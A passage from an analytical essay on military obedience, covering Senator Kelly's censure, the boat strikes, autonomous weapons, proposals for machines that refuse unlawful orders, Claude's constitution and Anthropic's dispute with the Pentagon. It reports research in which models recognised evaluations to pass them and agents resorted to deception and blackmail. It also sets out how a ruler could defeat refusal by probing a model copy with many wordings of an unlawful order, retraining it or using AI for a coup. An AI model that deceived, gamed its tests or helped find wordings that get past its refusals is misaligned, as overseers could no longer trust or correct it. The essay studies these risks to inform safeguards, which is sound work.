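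Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth could use military discipline against only one of the six, Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona, a retired Navy captain whom the military can recall to active duty. Hegseth censured him on 5 January 2026 and began proceedings to reduce his rank and pension. Kelly sued a week later. According to his *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), Hegseth had also threatened him with criminal prosecution if he kept making such statements.

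The government relies on *Parker v. Levy* (1974), in which the Supreme Court upheld the prison sentence of an Army doctor who had publicly urged soldiers to refuse to go to Vietnam. The justices accepted limits on soldiers' speech because of the "fundamental necessity for obedience", quoted in Reason's *D.C. Circuit Seems Disinclined To Let Pete Hegseth Punish a Senator* (2026). At a hearing in May, government lawyer John Bailey conceded that Kelly had never told anyone to disobey a lawful order, but argued that Hegseth had inferred that message from a pattern of statements, including Kelly's criticism of strikes on boats that allegedly carried drugs. Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight* reports that Bailey also said retired officers must give up the benefits of military membership if they want none of its obligations.

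Kelly's lawyers answer that he was restating the law, and that a senator on the Armed Services Committee has a duty to oversee the military. Judge Richard Leon found that Kelly would probably win on free speech grounds and blocked the punishment on 12 February. He wrote that no court had applied the limits on serving soldiers' speech to retired ones, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can DOD Limit Retirees’ Speech?*. At the appeal hearing in May, two of the three judges seemed to side with Kelly, and one remarked that the Naval Academy teaches the rule Kelly restated. The third seemed more sympathetic to Hegseth. The appeal was still pending in mid-September, according to RadarOnline's *Pete Hegseth Blocked From Punishing Mark Kelly Over Military Speech* (2026).

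A soldier who hears politicians from one party warn of illegal orders, without an example, may start to suspect any order that party dislikes. That would bring back the partisan refusals of the Curragh. This is a better argument against the lawmakers' video than the one the government made in court. But if the lawmakers had named particular orders, they would have been asking soldiers to take their side in disputes that no court had settled. The rule they repeated is correct, but soldiers still have to work out which orders it covers.

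### Who decides that an order is unlawful

The boat strikes show how little help a soldier may get with that question. By late October 2026 the strikes had killed at least 240 people, according to The Korea Times' *US military says 5 killed by strike on alleged drug boat* (2026). Trump says that the United States is in an armed conflict with the drug cartels, and that the strikes reduce the flow of drugs that kill Americans. In the first attack, a second missile killed the two people who had survived the first, and the White House defended it as lawful self-defence. Critics reply that no such armed conflict exists, that suspected smugglers are civilians, and that the military has not shown evidence that the boats carried drugs.

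The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives the executive branch legal advice, approved the campaign in an opinion issued on 5 September 2025, three days after the first strike. Truthout's *Trump Judicial Nominee at Center of GOP Drama* reports that the opinion is 49 pages long and remains classified. Members of Congress who have read it say it rests on the claim that there is an armed conflict. An advocacy group has filed a bar complaint against the official who signed it, alleging that he gave legal cover to unlawful killings.

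For most service members, an opinion like this settles the matter in practice. The drone operator who launches the first missile already had a good defence, and approval from senior government lawyers makes it even harder to call the order obviously unlawful.

Huber, a retired Army Reserve colonel, writes in *How Far Should Military Obedience Go?* that a lawyer's reassurance does not remove the duty to refuse a clearly unlawful order. Before judging anyone, he would ask whether they had accurate facts, honest legal advice and a real chance to say no. Only institutions can provide these. Even a senior officer may not be able to change much alone. Cole reports that the commander of US Southern Command, which covers the region, questioned whether the strikes were legal. The commander retired early, in December 2025, without publicly explaining why, and the strikes continued.

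Courts did more to restrain the deployment of troops to American cities than to restrain the boat strikes. States and cities sued over Trump's National Guard deployments, and federal judges in several places issued emergency orders against them. In December 2025 the Supreme Court left the order covering Illinois in force. Judges could step in because governors and mayors could sue quickly, while the troops were still there. The men on the boats had no one in a similar position to sue for them before the missile hit.

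Oversight after the strikes has been slow. The Pentagon's inspector general is reviewing whether the military followed its own targeting procedures, but not whether the strikes were legal. On 10 November 2026 the House of Representatives referred a resolution to impeach Hegseth to committee, avoiding a quick vote. In *Congress Has the Authority to Stop Extrajudicial Killings at Sea* (2026), Bert, a retired Coast Guard admiral, argues that a united Congress could end the strikes through the annual defence bill. Congress had not settled the question after more than a year, whereas the legislature in Seoul gave soldiers their answer in under three hours.

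A later government could still disagree with the Justice Department's lawyers. *How to Choose Which Military Members to Hold Accountable* (Maurer, 2026) discusses how a future administration could decide whom to prosecute over the strikes. According to Huber, Reuters has reported that the Justice Department also drafted an opinion supporting immunity for the troops involved. If that immunity holds, it will protect troops who trusted their government's lawyers, but it will also remove one of the few legal reasons they had to question the order.

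## Autonomous weapons and the loss of the soldier who can refuse

A drone operator who fires at a boat can rely on the government's lawyers, but he still has to agree to fire. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can attack without that agreement. Hannah Arendt imagined a ruler who could use robot soldiers to kill anyone at the push of a button. That is still some way off, because people design, approve, launch and repair these weapons. But fewer of them take part in the attack itself.

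### The decisions that remain

Designers decide which people and objects the software will treat as targets, and testers judge whether it recognises them reliably. Lawyers and officials approve the weapon. A commander picks an area, a time and a kind of target, an operator activates the weapon, and a crew charges, arms and maintains it. But no human decides, at the moment of firing, whether to fire at a particular person. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) gives the example of a drone that circles over a battlefield, identifies targets with an algorithm and fires missiles at them, with no human involved after someone sends it there.

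Heller argues in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that an autonomous weapon carries out rules people gave it and does not "decide" anything. On this view a human has still decided to kill, only earlier and about a category of target. If so, the people who could refuse are those who write the rules or activate the weapon, and they have to judge in advance a situation that a soldier on the spot could have seen.

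Many weapons leave a person some role in each attack. The table pairs the Pentagon's categories with the usual academic terms, which Just Security treats as roughly equivalent.

| Pentagon category | Academic term | Who can stop a particular attack |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Human in the loop | The operator, who selects the target |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Human on the loop | The operator, if he steps in quickly enough |
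| Autonomous | Human out of the loop | Possibly nobody after activation |

Suppose the president who wants the capital's road cleared replaces his forty officers with armed drones that need only three people: a commander to approve the launch, a technician to arm the drones and an operator to activate them. If each independently has a one-in-ten chance of refusing, the order fails 27% of the time. With forty officers equally likely to refuse, and ten enough to clear the road, the order would almost never fail. On these assumptions, machines make refusal more effective because the president needs all three people.

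He could easily get round that. Three loyal people are much easier to find than forty, and if each has only a 1% chance of refusing, the order fails about 3% of the time. The technician may arm the drones in the morning without knowing what they are for. None of the three has to see the crowd, and Milgram's volunteers refused less often when the victim was out of sight. They also don't stand in a line, where one soldier lowering his rifle could lead the other thirty-nine to do the same.

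### Orders that no soldier has to carry out

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, argues that replacing soldiers with machines could endanger even an established democracy. Today a general who wants to seize power has to persuade soldiers to help him. In mature democracies they rarely do, because they are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to be loyal too. If machines fully replaced soldiers, and their command structure put one person's orders above the law, that person could order a coup without having to persuade anyone. This would not require automating the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions that could keep other units from intervening.

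Forethought describes how a democracy that would never knowingly buy such a force might acquire one by neglect. Tension with a rival power rises, and officials hurry to buy robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, though nobody has settled which takes priority when the two conflict. The head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, so he has a legitimate-sounding reason to ask for obedience, and officers may not trust a machine to overrule them on a point of law. A developer could also create such a force by building in a secret loyalty to himself, or an attacker could take control of one by hacking many machines at once, which is impossible with human soldiers.

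The coup argument assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as planning and weapons design, along with robots that can do everything a soldier does. To clear the road in a crackdown, the president needs only machines that can find people in a street and shoot them. Crowds may therefore be in danger well before there is a danger of a one-man coup.

How much a ruler gains from such machines also depends on how willing his soldiers are to attack their fellow citizens. Iran's government found plenty of men willing to shoot in January 2026, while President Yoon in Seoul did not find enough who would drag lawmakers out of a building. Machines would help a ruler most where soldiers are least willing, which includes many democracies.

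Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International support the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty against autonomous weapons that people cannot meaningfully control. Human Rights Watch, as quoted by Heller, argues that machines would lack compassion, "a key safeguard against the killing of civilians". Heller thinks critics who make this argument mainly have in mind a soldier who disobeys an order to kill civilians, since a soldier already intent on murder is unlikely to have a change of heart.

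Heller answers that engineers could build weapons that disobey illegal orders. The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed storing the laws of war in a part of the machine's memory that nobody could change without two-key permission. The machine would then never attack anyone it had identified as a civilian, whoever gave the order. Human soldiers can disobey too, but Heller points to about twenty conflicts in which armed groups or governments were each deliberately killing more than 1,000 civilians a year. He concludes that soldiers seem far more likely to carry out illegal orders than to refuse them.

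That count leaves out any massacre that a ruler never ordered because he expected his soldiers to refuse. Arkin's two keys also depend on the people who hold them, and the president may appoint both holders. He might not need the keys, because a rule against attacking civilians depends on who counts as a civilian. If he declares the people in the road to be armed insurgents, and technicians update the target description to match, the machine can follow its rule and still kill them.

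### The man holding up his trousers

Soldiers sometimes decline to kill even when the law allows it. George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, saw a half-dressed enemy soldier running along the top of a trench. He could lawfully have shot him but did not, because "a man who is holding up his trousers isn't a 'Fascist'". The philosopher Michael Walzer collected this and similar stories of "naked soldiers" in *Just and Unjust Wars*, and Shany and Shereshevsky base their objection to autonomous weapons on these stories.

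Shany and Shereshevsky assume for the sake of argument that the machines obey international humanitarian law at least as well as people do. That law permits soldiers to kill enemy combatants but never obliges them to, so soldiers and commanders can always use less force than they are allowed, whether from pity, on principle or on a whim. They think this freedom is part of human dignity. It lets the soldier remain more than an instrument of the war, and it leaves the person he is aiming at some hope. A weapon that attacks every lawful target removes both, and could turn a war of selective force into one in which each side always uses all the force the law permits.

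Shany and Shereshevsky look to human rights law for a legal basis for human control over weapons, which humanitarian law does not mention. Some lawyers already do the same for privacy in wartime, on which humanitarian law has little. Shany and Shereshevsky would rely on the rights to life and dignity, though they doubt that states will accept this.

Heller thinks the freedom to spare is worth much less. Most killing in modern war happens at a distance, and a bombardier at 25,000 feet cannot see individual people. He cites figures from the Vietnam War suggesting that about 90% of soldiers fired at the enemy. Mercy can also get soldiers killed. At Anzio, in the Second World War, British soldiers saw a German enjoying the spring weather and scared him off instead of shooting him. Their sergeant complained that the man would now tell his friends where the British trenches were. Even Orwell's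 case is slightly weaker than it looks, since he admitted that he was a poor shot and would probably have missed.

Shany and Shereshevsky accept that a machine might save enough lives to outweigh their objection. They also accept that engineers might one day build weapons that imitate restraint, for example by sparing soldiers who are bathing. But that mercy would be programmed, and they see little sign that any state plans to build such a weapon.

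A hypothetical case shows why better compliance does not settle the matter. Suppose soldiers meet 100 combatants whom they may lawfully kill. They kill 90 and spare 10, but also kill 15 civilians, by mistake or in anger. A machine in their place kills all 100 combatants and 5 civilians. Either way, 105 people die. Anyone who thinks civilians have the stronger claim to protection will still prefer the machine, but a count of violations would leave out the 10 combatants whom the soldiers spared and the machine lawfully killed.

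Soldiers can choose to spare people they could lawfully kill. Losing that freedom would make war harsher but not more lawless. In a crackdown, where the killing is already unlawful, this loss therefore matters less than losing the soldiers who refuse unlawful orders.

### Better conduct on average

Heller expects machines to commit fewer violations than soldiers because soldiers are frightened, exhausted and angry. Arkin likewise wrote that engineers can design robots without the emotions "that cloud their judgment". Many civilians also die because somebody mistook them for fighters. Heller cites one estimate that such mistakes caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another that they caused about half of those in Afghanistan. Compassion cannot prevent a killing if the soldier thinks he is shooting at an enemy, but better sensors might. The people who program and activate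 a weapon can also think about its targets before the battle, when they have time to consult a lawyer and argue with a colleague.

This is a prediction about future machines, but if it is right, they could greatly reduce routine abuse, such as a soldier beating a prisoner because a friend died that morning. This would be a large benefit, since oversight has had only patchy success against such abuse.

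It would not address the worry about a leader who orders the abuse. Suppose a country's soldiers unlawfully kill 1,000 people a year in ordinary operations, and machines in their place would kill 300. Each year there is also some chance that the leader orders a massacre of 50,000 people. Soldiers would stop half of these massacres by refusing, while machines would carry out all of them. The table gives the expected number of unlawful deaths a year.

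| Yearly chance that the leader orders a massacre | Soldiers | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,250 | 800 |
| 2% | 1,500 | 1,300 |
| 5% | 2,250 | 2,800 |

Machines have the lower expected toll as long as the chance that a leader gives the order is below 2.8%. But a leader who no longer expects refusals may be more willing to give it. If replacing soldiers with machines raises the chance from 2% to 4%, the expected toll is 2,300, compared with 1,500 if the soldiers had stayed.

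All these figures are invented, and nobody can measure the real chance that a future president will order a massacre. But they show why it would not be enough for machines to break the law less often than soldiers in a trial. Such a trial measures conduct under commanders who want the law obeyed. Soldiers also differ, as the battalion at Józefów and Caspar's volunteers did, so some may resist a bad order. A thousand machines with the same software would respond to it in much the same way.

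### A few seconds to approve

Most proposals for keeping a person involved use the phrase "meaningful human control". The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that campaigns for limits on these weapons, set out three conditions that many later proposals follow. The person must understand the target area well enough to notice changes, have time to consider whether the attack is necessary and proportionate, and be able to call it off quickly.

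Heller doubts that people can meet these conditions in battle. Operators tend to trust a system that is usually right, and studies have found that neither expertise nor warnings eliminate this tendency. Human Rights Watch says an operator may have half a second to override a robot. Operators can also trust a system too little. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after overlooking data from the ship's combat system that showed the plane was climbing. Watching a screen for hours tires people, and they make more mistakes when they suddenly have to switch to a difficult decision. One person overseeing a swarm of drones could not follow all of its targets.

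Experiments on trust have produced more mixed results. According to Shany and Shereshevsky, one study found that national security experts were less willing to start military action when the intelligence had been analysed by AI rather than by people. In another, members of the public trusted highly trained people more than highly trained AI, but preferred poorly trained AI to poorly trained people.

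For Shany and Shereshevsky, it matters that the approver could say no, even if he nearly always defers to the machine, just as courts hold soldiers responsible for what they do under heavy pressure. The ability to refuse may be enough to preserve the freedom to spare, but it protects people from abuse only if somebody sometimes does refuse.

A hurried approver may also be answering the wrong question. He sees one figure on a screen and has to say whether it matches the target description. The right question is whether anyone should be shooting at this crowd. That depends on the whole operation, and an officer in the road could see the answer for himself.

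Rules meant to preserve refusal would therefore have to do more than require a human operator. Forethought suggests that orders to military AI should pass through several officials in the normal hierarchy, or need approval from several senior officers, possibly with a judge able to veto them. If three people must approve a launch, and each independently has a 30% chance of refusing an abusive one, they would stop it about 66% of the time. If each also wrongly refuses 5% of proper launches, they would block about 14% of those, which an army under attack might find intolerable.

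A law could also set a minimum crew for each group of weapons and require some of the crew to be near enough to see what is happening. Crew that close would be in danger, and keeping soldiers out of danger is a large part of the appeal of autonomous weapons. Heller himself thinks the most persuasive objection to these weapons is that having fewer soldiers killed makes it easier for democratic governments to go to war.

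### Who answers for the machine

Supporters of formal oversight would focus on the people who act before and after an attack. Heller prefers what the engineer M. L. Cummings calls "meaningful human certification", in which people would choose a lawful class of targets and establish, before anyone uses the weapon, that it can carry out the mission at least as well as soldiers. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions already requires many states to review the legality of new weapons. Shany and Shereshevsky would require governments to show in these reviews that a weapon's benefits outweigh the loss of human choice.

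Critics reply that this leaves an accountability gap, where a weapon could do something that would be a war crime if a person intended it, yet no person is guilty of a crime. A machine has no intent and cannot suffer punishment, so a court cannot convict it. The court can convict a programmer or operator who used the machine to commit a crime, knew it would commit one or, under some rules, took a reckless risk, but not if neither of them foresaw what the weapon would do.

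Heller answers that human soldiers leave the same gap. A soldier who honestly mistakes an ambulance for a tank has committed no war crime, however careless he was. A conviction can even be easier when many people are involved. If a weapon kills police because it cannot tell their uniforms from soldiers', the officer who launched it may not have known of the fault, but a programmer who did could be guilty of aiding the crime. The weapon's records may show what each of them did.

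Commanders can also be liable if they should have known that their subordinates were committing crimes and failed to act. In the case of Naser Orić, a Bosnian commander, an international tribunal held that prosecutors need not name the guilty subordinate if they can show he belonged to a group under the commander's control. But command liability still requires a subordinate's crime. If a weapon's error surprised everyone, no subordinate committed a crime, so the commander is not liable. After the first such error, he would find it much harder to claim that another one surprised him.

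Heller's comparison is fair on the law, but it leaves out how investigators learn of a crime. The My Lai massacre was exposed because soldiers talked about what they had seen. A company made up only of machines would have no soldiers to do this. Its logs could be more accurate than any witness, but the army that carried out the killing would normally hold them, so they would protect people only if someone outside the army could read them.

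Similarly, testing how well a weapon identifies targets does not show whether it would obey a criminal. Testers could check this by giving it an unlawful order in the name of the head of state. Forethought wants several independent groups to try to make AI systems break their rules in this way, across a wide range of situations.

The table lists the main rules that follow from each check, with an obvious way for a determined leader to get round them.

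| Rule | Check it supports | Way round it |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each attack | Refusal | Set a pace that leaves no time to think |
| Several officials approve each launch | Refusal | Appoint all of them |
| A minimum crew near the target area | Refusal | Pick a loyal crew or hide the purpose |
| Independent tests and legal review | Oversight | Change the software afterwards |
| Logs that outsiders can read | Oversight | Classify them |
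| Liability for commanders | Oversight | Promise pardons |

A leader can defeat any one of these rules, but defeating all of them takes more time and more accomplices, each of whom could refuse or talk.

### Washington and Geneva

Armies are already using weapons that can attack on their own, although it is hard to tell how often the weapons do so. Heller reports that Russia has used the Lancet and Ukraine the Punisher, both drones with a fully autonomous mode, and that such weapons had appeared earlier in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh. A person normally supervises each drone, however, and Heller found it unclear whether either had ever attacked in Ukraine without supervision. Reports of autonomous killings are difficult to verify because the wreckage looks the same whether or not a person triggered the attack.

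The United States has had a policy on autonomous weapons since 2012 and last revised it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) does not ban them. It requires rigorous testing of hardware and software, and the people who authorise or operate the weapons must follow the law of war. Designs must also let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the revision kept this ambiguous phrase from the 2012 version without clarifying it. A commander who approves a week-long mission over a whole district could argue that he has exercised an appropriate level of judgement.

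Hegseth's department has since made speed the priority. Three coordinated memoranda came out on 9 January 2026 (Holland & Knight, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, 2026). The main one, from the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War (2026), opens under the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". Its section on responsible AI is titled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism" (Defense One, 2026). The memo also orders officials to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services, a demand at the centre of the department's dispute with the AI company Anthropic. Such language leaves open who decides what is lawful, which in the boat strikes was the government's own lawyers.

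The memorandum also creates a Barrier Removal Board. According to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, the board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that slows the delivery of AI, unless a statute imposes it. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, so on that description the board could waive the directive's testing rules.

Congress could prevent this by writing the rules into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the 2027 defence bill on 10 June 2026 that would partly do so. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that it would require appropriate human judgement and let commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over force. The bill would also make some of the directive's testing rules law and require the department to report incidents with autonomous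 weapons to Congress, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, but the bill does not define human judgement. A U.S. Senate (2026) text on Senator Chris Coons's website goes further in one respect by requiring that operators be able to shut down deployed systems that behave illegally. This would help against a malfunction, and against an unlawful order if the operator were willing to shut the system down.

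International talks have moved more slowly. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a treaty that restricts weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects, and in 2016 its members set up a group of government experts on autonomous weapons. In November 2026 the members met in Geneva and gave the experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. According to Anews, the members did not decide whether the instrument will be binding and left the experts to make a recommendation. The UN Secretary-General had wanted states to agree on a binding treaty by the end of 2026. His disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible.

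The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. In a UN General Assembly committee a month earlier, 163 states had backed a call to negotiate an instrument. But members in Geneva decide by consensus, so a few military powers can hold up an agreement despite that majority.

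Even a binding agreement might not protect the crowd in the capital. The convention covers armed conflicts, including civil wars, but not riots and other internal disturbances. Unless its members give the new agreement a wider scope, a president could comply with it in every war and still send the same machines to clear the road.

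## Whether machines and their makers should refuse orders

Engineers could try to build machines that would refuse to clear the road. In machine refusal, a system declines an instruction that conflicts with a rule or goal built into it. Ronald Arkin's design for a weapon that never attacks anyone it has identified as a civilian was an early attempt. Lawyers and AI companies have since proposed much broader versions. The company that makes a system can also refuse, by declining to provide or permit certain uses of it. In 2026, one such supplier refusal led to two lawsuits between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon.

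### A machine that overrules its commander

Grimal and Pollard argue that future military robots should sometimes refuse a human commander's order. They compare this with an aircraft's anti-stall system, which lowers the nose when a pilot has raised it too far. People welcome that system because it corrects a dangerous mistake.

Their robot would follow "robot rules of engagement", a series of checks that each settle one question. It would keep verifying the target and weighing the likely harm to civilians against the military gain. It would also look for signs that the commander was acting out of revenge or to save himself. If it found such signs, it would reject even an order that complied with international humanitarian law. The most extreme order they consider is to launch nuclear weapons.

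This would give a robot more freedom to refuse than an American soldier has. A soldier who disobeys a lawful order because his commander is angry can go to prison. An angry commander may also still have chosen the right target. The aircraft comparison has a weakness too, which Grimal and Pollard mention in a footnote. In 2019 a malfunctioning anti-stall system led to the grounding of every Boeing 737 Max. That system only had to measure the angle of a wing, whereas a robot facing the crowd in the capital would have to judge whether a gunman was really behind the banner.

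Having several checks on an order helps only if they don't all fail on the same orders. Suppose each of five checks misses 30% of unlawful orders. If the misses are independent, only about 0.2% of unlawful orders will get past all five. But if a commander enters a false report of a gunman and every check relies on it, all five will approve the order.

In *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons*, Holland Michel argues that stopping a person from breaking the law is not the same as enabling him to obey it, an objection that would apply even to a machine that never made mistakes. If a commander orders a strike next to a large group of civilians and the weapon refuses, the commander has not chosen to follow the law. Holland Michel thinks the commander has not quite broken it either, and calls the commander's position "some third thing".

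The civilians would be alive either way. But the objection matters because the commander may later stop looking for mistakes he expects the machine to catch. Suppose his own checks stop 90% of the unlawful orders he might give, and the machine stops 90% of the rest, so that one in 100 gets through. If he comes to rely on the machine and stops only half of them himself, five in 100 get through, or 50 in 100 if somebody then switches off the machine's checks.

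### Machines that follow the law

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues make a broader proposal to prevent "AI henchmen", systems that serve their owners whether or not the owners' instructions are legal. An employee has to obey the law even when his employer tells him to break it. O'Keefe and colleagues would put a similar duty on AI systems without giving them the rights of a person. Hernandez Delgado (2025) summarises and criticises the proposal in *The Law-Following AI Framework*.

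Hernandez Delgado thinks existing law could accommodate this. A Spanish investment fund, for example, is not a legal person, but it has a tax number and its own assets, and courts can fine it. A fine on a robot's assets would do little to stop a president who controls the treasury, so approval in advance matters more here. O'Keefe and colleagues recognise that lawsuits often fail when abuse is hard to detect or officials have immunity. For high-risk uses, especially by governments, they would require certification that a system follows the law well enough before it enters service.

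A certification law would partly answer the objection that states will not buy weapons that disobey, because it would forbid them to buy any other kind. States also already accept some refusals. Holland Michel points out that calls for failsafes in weapons are calls for a form of machine refusal, and no army wants a missile that will attack its own side. But a government that accepts a failsafe may not accept a machine that can overrule its orders, and it would probably choose the officials who certify its weapons.

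O'Keefe and colleagues would rather have machines follow the law than a developer's values, because laws come from a political process and developers do not represent society. Hernandez Delgado replies that laws can be outdated or serve dominant groups. A machine that follows only the letter of the law may also circumvent the law's purpose, but following that purpose requires the moral judgements the proposal was meant to avoid.

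South Korea's six hours of martial law show how hard those judgements could be. The Constitutional Court took four months to rule against President Yoon's decree. A machine designed to treat decrees as valid until a court rules otherwise might therefore have followed his order to remove the lawmakers. To refuse, it would have had to decide a constitutional question that night, as some Korean officers did.

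### Claude and the soldier who will not fire

Anthropic trains its language model, Claude, partly on *Claude's Constitution*, a statement of the values and behaviour it wants the model to have. The document raises the same concern as Arendt, that machines could replace the people whose cooperation a ruler needs. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that an illegitimate seizure of power has traditionally required. "Just as a human soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters", Claude should refuse to help with such a seizure, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

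Most of the document relies on Claude's judgement, but it also lists a few things Claude must never do, including helping anyone seize an extreme and illegitimate degree of control over a society. An order to clear one road might not qualify, so Claude would have to judge it by other questions in the document, such as whether the people giving the order are respecting constitutional limits, whether courts, elections and the press can hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. An officer at the scene would also find these questions difficult, but he can see the crowd, while a language model may have only what somebody has typed.

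The absolute rules forbid Claude from taking certain actions but do not require it to stop others from taking them, so they would not lead it to intervene as Hugh Thompson did at My Lai. Anthropic accepts that this will sometimes lead to a bad outcome, because it wants the rules to be predictable.

Anthropic also wants Claude, for now, to give human oversight priority over its own ethical judgement, because training is imperfect and might have given the model bad values that nobody has noticed. Claude may decline to take part in something, but it should not undermine people who have proper authority to stop or correct it. This is sensible if the model is wrong and its overseers are right, but in a crackdown the overseers may be the ones in the wrong. The document protects only legitimate oversight, but a ruler who gains control of the model can have it retrained even if his authority is illegitimate.

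The company wrote the document for the models it offers to the public, and says that some of its specialised models do not fully fit it. It also acknowledges that Claude may not always behave as the document describes.

### A thousand machines and one answer

Anthropic asks Claude to treat its answers as policies, because many people may send it the same message. Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending that message and choose the best response to all of them. A model's decision can apply to every machine that runs it, whereas an officer in the line decides about one crowd.

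Suppose a ruler has 1,000 armed robots and needs 800 of them, so his order fails if more than 200 refuse. If the robots all run the same model and receive the same order and information, they will either all refuse or all obey. The table compares them with 1,000 soldiers who decide independently.

| Chance of refusing | Order fails with 1,000 soldiers | Order fails with 1,000 machines running one model |
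|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost never | 10% |
| 20% | 48% | 20% |
| 30% | Almost always | 30% |
| 90% | Almost always | 90% |

The machines give more protection when refusal is rare, because 100 soldiers who refuse are too few to stop the order. The soldiers become the better protection as refusal grows more common. At a 30% refusal rate, about 300 soldiers refuse, enough to stop it, while the machines still obey 70% of the time. Real soldiers influence one another, so their results would fall between the two columns.

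A model that refuses 90% of abusive orders offers less protection if a ruler can try several models. If five are available and each independently has a 90% chance of refusing, there is a 41% chance that at least one will obey.

A ruler could also privately test different wordings of an unlawful order on a copy of the software until one works, which he can't do with an officer because nobody can copy a person. If the model refuses 99% of wordings and each attempt is independent, staff who try 300 wordings have about a 95% chance of finding one that works. They can then send it to all 1,000 machines.

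A ruler who controls the model can change its answers more directly. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of Anthropic's lawsuits, explains that a Claude model on the Pentagon's systems does not change by itself, and that Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down. To change its behaviour, the company has to train a new model and replace the old one. That protects the Pentagon from interference by the company, but it also means that a single replacement could change the answer of every machine, whereas a president who wants to replace forty reluctant officers has to find forty willing ones.

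Having one model also makes mistaken refusals more dangerous. If 1,000 soldiers each refuse one proper order in 1,000, about one of them fails to act on any given order. If 1,000 machines share a model that errs at the same rate, they all stop together about once in every 1,000 orders. In a force that gives 200 orders a day, this would happen about every five days, possibly in the middle of a battle.

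An override could correct such mistakes. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue that a machine should give reasons for refusing and that people should often be able to overrule it. A passenger could force a robot taxi to make an illegal U-turn on the way to hospital if he accepted the legal liability. But nobody could overrule a refusal that protected other people from serious harm. A patient who wanted a glass of water could not call a robot nurse away from someone in cardiac arrest.

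These rules do not suit weapons. If nobody could overrule a refusal that protected others from harm, a commander could not correct a machine that wrongly refused to fire at enemy soldiers. If the commander could overrule it by accepting liability, the president could also overrule a machine that refused to clear the road, and he has little reason to fear liability if he appoints the prosecutors.

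### What tests can and cannot show

Testers can give a model unlawful orders and count how many it refuses, but a model that refuses all 300 orders in a test could still plausibly have a true failure rate as high as 1%. That is the rate in the rehearsal example, where the ruler's staff would probably find a wording that worked.

A model may also behave better in tests than in use. Hernandez Delgado cites research by Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) in which models could recognise an evaluation and adjust their behaviour to pass it. In experiments at Anthropic, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that AI agents sometimes resorted to deception and blackmail, often despite explicit prohibitions. Developers have since replaced the models of that period, so how often current ones would do the same is unclear, but these results show why a good test score may not be enough. Hernandez Delgado calls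 the danger "performative compliance" and recommends tests designed to detect it, along with monitoring after a system enters service.

Tests can also help a buyer get rid of refusals. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new Claude model, partly with prompts that imitate its real work, before the Pentagon approves it. An army could use such tests to choose the weapon that most reliably refuses unlawful orders, but it could also use them to reject any model that refuses.

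### The two uses Anthropic excluded

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was mainly about a contract. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for these agencies allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Defense Department gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance while those limits were in force. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

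That autumn, during talks about a wider deployment, the Department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

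Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until five o'clock on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise, he said, he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Department's partners. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

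On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On 3 March he formally designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic (2026) explains in its appeal brief that it had to challenge the designation under each law separately, in a federal trial court in California and in the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit).

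### Elected control and reliable weapons

The Department's case starts from democratic control. Voters elected the president, not Amodei, and Congress can ban any use of AI it thinks is wrong. In a statement quoted in the California ruling, Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". This is Feaver's "right to be wrong" applied to a supplier. If one company may stop a lawful use because it fears mass surveillance, another may stop one because it dislikes a particular war or president. Defence policy would then depend partly on the views of suppliers' executives.

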